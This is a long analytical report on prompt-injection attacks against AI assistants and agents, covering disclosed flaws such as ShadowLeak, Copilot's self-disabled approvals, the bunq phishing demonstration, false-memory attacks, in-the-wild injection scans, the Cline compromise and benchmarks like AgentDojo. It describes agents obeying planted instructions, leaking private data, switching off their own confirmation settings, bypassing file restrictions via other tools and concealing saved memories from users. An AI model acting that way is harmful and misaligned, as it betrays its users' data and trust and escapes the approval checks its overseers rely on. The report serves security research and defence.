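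An approved site can leak data if a stranger can read what an assistant sends there. Vendors usually approve a site based on whether its owner is honest, which doesn't rule this out. The risk exists on sites that store strangers' submissions and sites that forward requests elsewhere. These include many of the services businesses use most, so a short list of well-known sites may offer less protection than it appears to.

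### Leaks from the vendor's own servers

In the attacks that use images, the request leaves from the user's browser, where the employer's network monitoring might record it. The security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT that leaked data in a way this monitoring could not record. The flaw affected Deep Research, an agent that browses for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect the agent to Gmail and other sources. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an ordinary-looking email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked the agent to research the inbox, it read the email, picked out private details from other messages and opened a web address containing those details.

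The agent opened that address from OpenAI's servers, and neither the address nor the data passed through the user's computer. An employer that blocked every unapproved website on its own network would therefore not have prevented the leak, and would have had little to examine afterwards. Training staff wouldn't have helped much either, because the user only asked for a summary or a piece of research.

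In its demonstration, Radware extracted an employee's name and address from a personnel email. The company says many other kinds of data could leak, such as login details, deal terms and legal strategy, and argues that the same method would work through any source connected to the agent, such as Google Drive or Teams. That is plausible, since the agent reads all of them in the same way, but Radware demonstrated the leak only with Gmail.

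The agent refused Radware's first attempts at the attack, and a later version worked only about half the time. Radware reports that the final version succeeded in every repeated test but doesn't give the number of tests. It also found that the web tool had no restriction comparable to the lists of approved sites that apply to images, so once the agent followed the attacker's instructions, it could send the data almost anywhere.

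According to Radware, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 without telling the firm, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Also in September, Zvika Babo, a lead researcher on ShadowLeak, reported several more flaws in ChatGPT. They could leak data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI fixed these flaws, which Radware named ZombieAgent, in mid-December.

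### A leak through the choice of links

Anthropic had designed the web tool in its Claude app to prevent the kind of request that ShadowLeak used. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or a web search had returned it. If Claude followed a planted instruction to add private data to an address and open the result, the software blocked the request, because neither the user nor a search had supplied the new address.

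In July 2026 the developer Ayush Paul published a way around this restriction. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker could set up a site with many permitted links and use planted text to tell Claude which to follow. Claude never had to write an address, because the attacker learned the data from the order in which the requests arrived.

This is a slow way to leak data. If a page offers 26 links, one for each letter, each choice reveals at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A name takes perhaps a dozen requests, while a long document would take thousands. But short facts can be valuable, and Claude had access to many. Its memory feature condenses a user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs, which the app adds to every new conversation, and a separate tool can search the full history.

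*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) shows a server log containing the author's name, employer and home town. These details are much less revealing than the "deepest, darkest secrets" mentioned in the article's subtitle, although a home town is a common answer to a bank's security question. The attack only required Claude to visit the attacker's site during a conversation with the user. The site showed the planted text only to Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong.

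Anthropic paid no reward for the report, saying its own staff had already found the problem. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), posted on 15 July, six days after Paul's post, Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. That blocks this way of leaking data but makes the product somewhat less useful, because following links from one page to the next is a large part of browsing.

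The gap was a documented feature, not a coding error. When Anthropic released a version of the tool for developers in September 2025, it listed fetched pages among the permitted sources of addresses. In *web fetch tool*, the documentation for a 2026 version, Anthropic gives the same list and warns that data could still leak. It advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, and suggests switching it off if leaks are a concern. Willison describes a change to the Claude app, so an assistant that another company builds on the developer tool may not have the same protection.

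### How vendors responded

Vendors took between six weeks and five months to fix the four flaws for which both dates are available. The dates for ForcedLeak come from ThaiCERT.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | About five months |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About seven weeks |
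| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | Six weeks |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | About three months |

Customers were exposed for longer than this, since each flaw existed before anybody reported it. But these products run on the vendors' servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once. When companies install software themselves, many remain vulnerable for months after a patch appears. The usual risk scores don't account for this difference very well. In November 2026, 17 months after Microsoft's fix, the GCVE entry for EchoLeak still carried an automated forecast of about a 7% chance of exploitation within the next 30 days.

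Where the details are public, these fixes too usually blocked one route by which data could leave. That doesn't make a model less likely to obey planted text, so the next route found may work just as well. A list of fixed flaws therefore gives customers little reassurance about the next feature the vendor adds, particularly if that feature can contact outside systems in a new way.

Some vendors don't treat such a leak as an urgent flaw. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that a planted web page could get Google's coding tool Antigravity to send a developer's passwords and code to an outsider. Antigravity normally refuses to open files that a project excludes from its shared code, but the agent got around this by using a different tool. Google already listed data exfiltration through the product's browser agent as a known issue. Willison notes that Google was working on the problem but paid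 no rewards for reports of it.

Cursor, another coding tool, gave a similar answer in August 2025 when the security company Zenity showed that a customer's support ticket could lead to the theft of a developer's access keys. Cursor called this a known issue and recommended that users connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison considers that advice very hard to follow because an attacker's text can arrive in many ways. For example, almost all the messages in a support queue come from strangers.

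## Reported flaws that made assistants act against their users

If an assistant can send mail, change records, place orders or run commands, an attacker who controls it through injected text can do the same, within the permissions those tools have, as well as read private data. Blocking the routes by which data leaves does little to prevent damage from these actions.

Vendors often make such an assistant ask for the user's approval before it does something risky. This helps only if the approval step covers the action the attacker wants and the attacker can't switch it off. Several of the flaws below exist because one of those conditions wasn't met.

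### Phishing inside a banking app

bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's account. Anyone who sends a customer money can write a description to go with the transfer, and the assistant could read these descriptions. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain how their security company, Blue41, used this in a controlled demonstration.

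Blue41 transferred €0.02 to a bunq customer with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant in bunq's app about recent transactions, the software fetched the list and passed it to the model, which followed the instructions. The assistant then displayed a request to log in again that seemed to come from the bank. Because the message appeared inside the app and could mention real transactions, the customer saw none of the usual signs of phishing, such as an odd sender's address.

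The attack misused only the assistant's ability to look up transactions and reply. Neither action required the customer's approval, because a bank has no reason to ask customers for permission before answering their questions. The last safeguard was the customer's own suspicion. bunq's filters caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed a version that resembled ordinary transaction data.

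Blue41 discussed several remedies with bunq: giving the model transaction descriptions only when a question requires them, separating data from instructions, restricting links in answers and monitoring for unusual replies. The two companies then confirmed that bunq's changes had resolved the flaw, though Vissers and Van hamme don't specify what those changes were. Their account also promotes Blue41's work and gives no success rate.

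The demonstration ended with a message on a screen, so it shows that an attacker could deliver credible phishing but not that customers would fall for it. A transfer also exposes the attacker more than an email does, because police can trace the bank account it comes from, although criminals often use accounts in other people's names. If the assistant had been able to make payments, an attacker might not have needed the customer's help.

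### Prices and orders at a vending machine

Andon Labs built Vendy, a shop agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office and so has power over money and goods. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test of Vendy by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by making it compete against other models.

GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then used its attack on the live agent and achieved all three goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

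A shopkeeper sometimes has good reason to do each of these things, so banning particular actions would not have worked. The system's minimum price was $0.50, the price the attacker obtained. A minimum suited to a can of drink gives almost no protection to a $100 item, but a limit based on each item's cost would have protected it. The software could also refuse to cancel an order unless the request came from the customer who placed it. OpenAI doesn't say whether a person had to approve any of the three actions, so it is unclear whether an approval step was missing or failed. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still in testing in July 2026.

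The test was somewhat easier than a real attack, because an ordinary customer wouldn't have a close copy of the agent to practise on. It also covered a single machine with little at stake. But the agent was in real use, and an attack developed entirely on the copy worked against it.

### Coding tools that could change their own permissions

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, works inside the code editor VS Code. In 2025 its agent mode normally asked the developer before running a command, but it could create and edit project files without asking, including a file where a setting could turn off those approvals.

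In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could get Copilot to edit its settings file, turn off every confirmation and then run commands on the developer's computer. The text could arrive in source code, on a web page or in a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request posted to a project. Rehberger's demonstrations opened the calculator, a customary harmless proof that commands can run, then downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote control server. An attacker with this access can steal the developer's keys or alter code that other people will install.

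Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, fixed it in August. More broadly, Rehberger recommended that a person approve an agent's edits before they take effect, as many other code editors already required. The flaw's entry in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). In it, the US cybersecurity agency rated the technical impact as total but recorded no exploitation as of 13 August. The agency also judged that attackers could not automate the attack, which needs a developer to act first.

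Exceptions can also weaken an approval step. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes another of Rehberger's findings from the same week. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running most commands, but it ran a small set without asking, and some of those could send data to an outside server.

Developers would like fewer interruptions, but allowing fewer exceptions causes more of them. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested several models in Copilot and found that injections could reliably trick even the most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Stack, he expected that better models might eventually need fewer confirmations but thought that people still had to monitor them carefully. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so the finding doesn't show how easily a current model would fail.

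### Browser agents with the user's logins

A browser agent can open pages, fill in forms and click buttons on sites where the user is already logged in. This conflicts with the same-origin policy, a rule that has kept websites from reading each other's content since 1995. Under the policy, an unsafe site open in one tab cannot read a bank account open in another, but an agent that can read both may carry information between them.

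Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products early in the year. In a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a malicious page embedded content from another site. When the user asked for a summary, text planted on the page got the agent to include the embedded content and enter it all into a form that went to the attacker. The user had approved only a summary. The attack works only if the other site allows pages to embed it, which many sensitive sites don't.

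Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for this kind of theft if an injection succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that the conditions existed for an attacker to forge a user's actions on another site, but they did not carry out full attacks of that type.

The University of Washington reported that agents with fewer permissions were generally safer, but the least risky product, Firefox's AI Mode, could also do the least. There may be a better compromise. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that these browsers frequently broke the same-origin policy even when nobody was attacking them. They built a mechanism to enforce the policy and added it to an open-source browser, which remained useful and slowed only slightly.

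In July 2026 Manifold Security reported a different kind of flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites. The extension could start nine built-in tasks when the user clicked a button on Claude's website. Three of them read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. The extension didn't check that a person had made the click, so any other extension able to run code on that website could fake the click.

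In the default mode, Claude still asked the user to approve the task before reading anything. If the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it. Both ratings are for a victim who has already installed a malicious or compromised extension. The demonstration showed that a fake click could start a task, but it did not show any mail reaching an attacker.

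The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had already stopped web pages from giving Claude their own instructions and allowed only the nine tasks. Manifold reported the fake clicks on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but the relevant code was unchanged eight versions later, and there was still no patch on 14 July. Until one arrived, users could protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions with access to Claude's website.

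The fake click exploits an ordinary confused deputy flaw, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority. A programmer can fix it by checking where the click came from. Manifold classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker supplies no text and only chooses among Anthropic's own prompts. The model therefore has no hostile instruction to recognise, and the attack worked equally well with three different Claude models. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, oversimplifies by tracing this finding and three others from the same ten days to one shared flaw.

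### False memories

An injection stored in an agent's memory can affect a user long after the agent has read it. The memory may also not preserve where information came from. According to the University of Washington's account, Roesner says some browser agents mixed material from different sites, probably while condensing their memories. An agent might refuse an instruction on a web page but follow it later, when it appears to be part of the agent's own notes.

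Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in an agent that reads a working mailbox. The attack succeeded only if the email got the agent to save the memory, kept it from telling the user and changed its behaviour in a later session. The memories concerned matters such as health, money and computer security.

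When the agents checked mail in the background, the whole attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases for OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 71.4% for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked the agent to check the mail and was there to read its reply, the rates were 75% for OpenClaw and 48.2% for the Claude Code agent.

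These figures are higher than they would be for false memories in general, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the 108 of 200 candidates that changed an agent's behaviour when written directly into its memory. The attack also required a specially trained model to write the emails. Simple hand-written injections never achieved the full result against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

The attack misused the agent's ability to edit its own notes without approval. As a remedy, the researchers had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack then fully succeeded in 1.8% to 23.2% of cases across four combinations of agent and model, but the agents still saved the false memory in 34% to 95% of cases. The request mostly made them disclose the change, so an attentive user could delete it. It offers much less protection in background runs, where there may be nobody reading the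 report.

### What a disclosure can establish

A published flaw is strong evidence that a product in use could fail in a particular way, especially when others confirm it. Two other researchers found the Copilot flaw independently, and Microsoft reproduced it. The same is true of the better-documented leaks, such as EchoLeak.

Disclosures can't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers usually revise an attack until it works and then publish that version without counting the failures. Disclosures also can't show how many customers attackers have harmed, because the researchers attack their own accounts.

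The number of flaws reported in a product also depends on who has looked for them. In August 2025 Rehberger published new findings almost daily, so a chart of coding-agent flaws would show a jump that month even if the products had not changed. Some products get little formal scrutiny. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, placed Comet in its highest category for autonomy but found no documented third-party testing and no published safety evaluation specific to the agent. Outside researchers have since attacked Comet several times, and their reports are much of the evidence available to buyers.

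Even a thorough investigation may not help buyers identify the vulnerable product. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft through browser agents but names none of them, because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. OpenAI and Perplexity declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report. After the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser agents in August 2026, some of their vendors declined to issue a patch, according to Callahan.

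Other flaws stay hidden from the public because the vendor pays the researcher and publishes nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes three coding agents that work through GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically when somebody posts to a project. The researcher Aonan Guan got the agents to reveal access keys by planting text in issues and in proposed code changes. Anthropic paid $100 for the report and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500, but no vendor issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

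The Next Web's report appears accurate except that it calls Google's payment undisclosed. Guan's post, which ThreatCluster republished, gives it as $1,337. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, also found no CVEs or advisories, although Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and added a warning to its documentation. All these accounts rely heavily on Guan, but anyone can check whether a CVE exists.

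Failing to disclose a flaw does more harm when customers install the software themselves than when it runs on the vendor's servers, because a company can keep using an old version, and the scanners that search for vulnerable software rely on CVE numbers.

Vendors have since handled some similar flaws more openly. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that the security company Novee presented in August 2026. In September a researcher showed that one malicious extension could take over the assistants in five browser products, a finding called BragJack. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) puts the bounties for it at more than $20,000.

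| Finding | Published | Formal record |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot switching off its own approvals | August 2025 | CVE |
| Guan's theft of keys from three coding agents | April 2026 | None |
| Fake clicks in Claude for Chrome | July 2026 | None by 14 July |
| Novee's attacks on three coding agents | August 2026 | CVE for Claude Code, a severity score of 10 for Google's Gemini CLI, a documentation change for OpenAI's Codex |
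| BragJack, in five browser products | September 2026 | CVEs for Chrome and Edge |

Whether a flaw receives a CVE number depends partly on the vendor's policy, so a buyer who compares products by counting CVEs may favour the vendor that discloses the fewest flaws.

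## Attacks seen outside the laboratory

To find out how people other than researchers use prompt injection, security teams and academics have searched web archives, email traffic and the data that security products collect.

An indirect injection causes harm in four stages: somebody plants the text, a model reads it, the model follows the instruction, and a person or company suffers a loss. A search of web pages can confirm only that somebody planted the text. The assistant's operator may have logs showing that a model read it and what the model did next, but operators rarely publish them. A loss becomes public only if the victim notices it, connects it to the assistant and tells somebody.

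### Planted text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, often in groups of near-identical ones, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to a machine.

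The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and the categories overlap because some injections had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the model's output | 8,894 |
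| Keeping AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data were aimed only at the system prompt. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but much of it is probably self-defence. Site operators planted about 80% of the injections found in Common Crawl on their own sites, and the main targets were programs that copy web content in bulk. A site owner who feeds nonsense to these programs is not really attacking the public, but an assistant summarising the page for an ordinary visitor might receive it too.

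Many of these injections may never reach a model, because about half were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends ahead of the page. A product that passes only the page's text to its model leaves the headers out.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would obey the planted instructions by asking 13 of them to summarise 100 of the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, at 8%, while commercial models of undisclosed size obeyed in five of 800 runs. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. Some of the low rates reflect models failing on very long pages rather than resisting the injection. The test covered only summaries, so it gives little indication of what an agent with tools would do.

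Google also scanned several editions of Common Crawl between November 2025 and February 2026. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, used its Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts at promotion, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and one of the published examples was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

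Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% over the period, but Google published no counts with that percentage, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or a great many. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, which seems likely as agents gain more access.

Both searches missed email, most social media and anything behind a login. They could also miss injections with unfamiliar wording, and pages that show their instructions only to AI agents, as the site in Paul's attack on Claude's memory did.

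### Scams aimed at agents and assistants

Security companies have found smaller numbers of more clearly malicious pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, draws on data sent back by the company's security products. It describes a page from December 2025 that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI ad checker approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on an ad checker in actual use.

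Other pages in the collection contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service or delete a database. Unit 42 rated each attack's severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which techniques succeed. A "critical" rating describes the possible damage and doesn't mean that any occurred.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026) describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. One page was written to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42's collection includes the same page, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice. Another page was written to obtain an access key, but it also mentioned a secret answer of the kind used in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

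Sewani writes that every case ends when "a real-world action executes". The evidence presented is the pages' source code, which shows that somebody planted instructions but not that any agent carried them out.

Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler involved more effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers probably expected to make money, since they worked on search rankings as well as hidden text.

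Attackers have also put instructions in email, which the web crawls couldn't cover. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The message listed the same address as sender and recipient, so it resembled internal correspondence, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, a common way to keep scanners from inspecting a file, and the message included the password.

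The hidden text was meant for the assistant. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that if the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as genuine or urgent in an inbox summary and so prompt the recipient to open it. Breaking the lethal trifecta would not stop this kind of attack, because the recipient takes the harmful action.

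Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant misled its user. The company's other examples include an invoice email with hidden text meant to make the assistant list a change in a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. An employee who acted on that could send a real payment to the attacker.

Criminals are also developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026). This shows interest but not harm, since attackers make a tool before they plant any text. It still matters because a packaged tool could let people use the published research without understanding it. Google's scan suggests that few attackers had used that research by February.

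### Injections by ordinary businesses

Businesses, as well as criminals, write prompt injections. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to influence what an assistant remembers. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a seller of security products, in fields such as health, finance and law.

The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could bias the assistant's advice weeks later. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as a way to improve a company's visibility in AI answers.

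These prompts are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection because a third party writes them, but they reach the model as the user's own message. Training a model to distrust web pages therefore offers little protection against them.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not count clicks or altered memories. It found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. A real case would be hard to recognise because a biased recommendation looks much like an ordinary one.

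Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing company, had a different motive. In early December 2026 a developer using the name ZengLeiPro reported that the company's official command-line tool had begun to return errors after about an hour of normal use. Some contained a long block of English text addressed to the AI agent running the queries. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what it asked the agent to send back:

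- the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address used for code changes
- the agent's name and model
- the location of the project's code
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

The developer repeated the cloud queries with a separate program and found that the responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, which made tampering by an outsider unlikely. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed that it had sent such prompts.

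Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a rule that blocked the requests and asked about the environment they came from, and that it would have used the answers only for security. It promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. The explanation is incomplete because the developer also got the prompt after a single request that carried the tool's exact identifier. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but this is unconfirmed.

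The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent supplied any. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

A cloud provider has a legitimate interest in detecting abuse, but this one could have asked its customer instead of trying to get the information from the customer's agent, perhaps without the customer seeing the request. Cursor's advice to connect only to sources with trusted content would not have helped, since the text came from a supplier the customer was already paying. Whatever the company's reason for collecting them, the agent's instructions and list of tools would also be useful to an attacker.

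### A confirmed theft through a coding tool

In February 2026, a prompt injection was one step in an attack that reached thousands of downloads. Cline makes a coding agent and distributes a command-line version through npm, a public registry of software packages. Its developers also used an AI bot to sort GitHub issues, which anyone can post.

The attacker put an instruction in the title of an issue. The bot read the title and followed the instruction, which gave the attacker a way to obtain the token that lets Cline publish new versions. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attacker's first access to that issue. The attacker may have learned of the weakness from an account that a security researcher, Adnan Khan, had published on 9 February after getting no response from Cline.

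On 17 February the attacker used the token to publish a new version of Cline's tool. It differed from the previous one only in an added step that installed the OpenClaw agent on the user's computer. Cline withdrew the version and revoked the token about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected than the headline implies, because one person or an automated system can download a package several times.

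Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that no malicious code reached users, since OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. That is true of the package but somewhat understates the problem. Users got an agent they had not asked for, with broad access to their computers, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver something much worse. The confirmed harms are the stolen token and the unwanted installations. Nobody has shown that the attacker took users' private data.

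In October 2026, the company Forever Security described another attempt, which used an instruction file found in a Downloads folder. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) says the file was written to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. This is evidence that somebody planted the text on a computer where an agent might find it, but not that Codex followed the instructions.

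### How far the published cases got

The numbers fall sharply after the first stage. The table counts injections by outsiders and businesses, and leaves out researchers' demonstrations.

| Stage | Published cases |
|---|---|
| Text planted | 15,387 injections in the largest search, 50 prompts in Microsoft's, and the smaller collections and campaigns described above |
| Text read by a model | Two clear cases, Alibaba Cloud and Cline |
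| Instruction followed | One, Cline |
| Loss suffered | One, Cline |

Alibaba Cloud is in the second row because an agent was running the developer's queries, so the text very probably entered the agent's context. The table also leaves out direct injection, such as the Bing Chat leak of 2023.

The figure of two is surely far too low. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in their crawl, about two thirds of the copies available from a year earlier already contained an injection. AI search tools and crawlers have probably read many of these pages, but nobody has published the logs that would show it. The last two rows are harder to interpret.

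### Why there are so few confirmed losses

Serious attacks may be rare, or may mostly fail. The evidence from the web supports this. Very few of the planted instructions sought data, commercial models seldom followed them, and most of the people who planted them seem to have been defending their content, promoting something or joking. Criminals can also steal data without manipulating a model, for example by getting a backdoor onto developers' computers. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026.

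A low success rate is less reassuring when many assistants read the same text, though. If commercial models obey 0.6% of the time, a page that they read 1,000 times might succeed about six times. (The true number could easily be zero or much higher, because a model tends to respond to the same text in the same way.)

Victims may also fail to notice a leak, particularly when the data leaves from the vendor's own servers, as in ShadowLeak. A company that does discover one may be unable to trace it to an email that an assistant summarised months before, or may prefer not to disclose it.

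The two cases that got furthest became public because their effects were easy to see. Cline's attacker published an altered product under the company's name, and a developer received Alibaba Cloud's prompts instead of the answers they expected. An attacker who quietly copied a mailbox would have caused neither effect.

The lack of confirmed losses probably has different explanations for different products. For products that read public web pages, the rarity of attacks is a good explanation, because researchers have looked at more than a billion addresses and found mostly crude text with little criminal purpose. Mailboxes, support queues and code projects hold more valuable data, and nobody has published a comparable count for them. For assistants connected to those sources, the lack of confirmed losses is only weak evidence of safety.

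Bait like the kind Dragos used could provide better evidence. Researchers could put working keys in mailboxes connected to ordinary assistants and wait for somebody to try them. The assistants' logs would then show whether an injection had leaked the keys.

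## Public contests and benchmark experiments

In experiments, researchers set up an agent, attack it or invite others to, and record every attempt. They can therefore measure how often attacks succeed, which disclosures of flaws can't show.

### How researchers build a test

The researchers give the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's appointments. They put the injection in something the agent will read and an outsider could plausibly have written, such as an email or a calendar invitation. They also define a forbidden outcome, such as the agent sending a security code to a stranger. After the run, a judge decides whether that happened. Most tests also check whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that did nothing would pass the security check.

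*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that many later studies build on. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a travel agency and an online bank, with 97 user tasks in total. Each environment also has a list of attacker goals, and the software tries every goal against every user task in that environment. The workspace's 40 tasks and six goals make 240 of the 629 test cases.

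Ordinary code judges the outcome by checking what the agent changed in the mailbox, calendar or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. In *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while programmed checks counted 15.4%, so two studies could differ by about four points only because they judge attacks differently.

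In 2024, every model tested solved fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks, even without an attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker models often obeyed the injection but then failed to carry out the attacker's task.

### From 11% to 81%

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was then one of the most resistant to the benchmark's attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025, describes the results of new attacks that CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote for this model.

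The new attacks were developed on a random selection of workspace tasks and tested on others that had been held back. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they did not depend on details of the workspace.

Both tests used the same model. The 11% showed only how well it resisted familiar attacks, which is of limited use to a company whose attackers can write new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but tests that use fixed attacks still have this limitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports that several recent models score at or near 0% on a modified version of AgentDojo and its standard attack, but warns that this does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

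CAISI also tested the effect of repeating an attack. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work later. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

If each try had a 57% chance of achieving any given goal, 25 tries would almost guarantee success. The average reached only 80% because the goals differed greatly in difficulty. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program usually worked the first time, but stealing a large amount of data rarely did. Both can be disastrous, so a company should consider the success rate for the outcome it fears and how often an attacker could try, rather than rely on the average.

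### 1.8 million attempts

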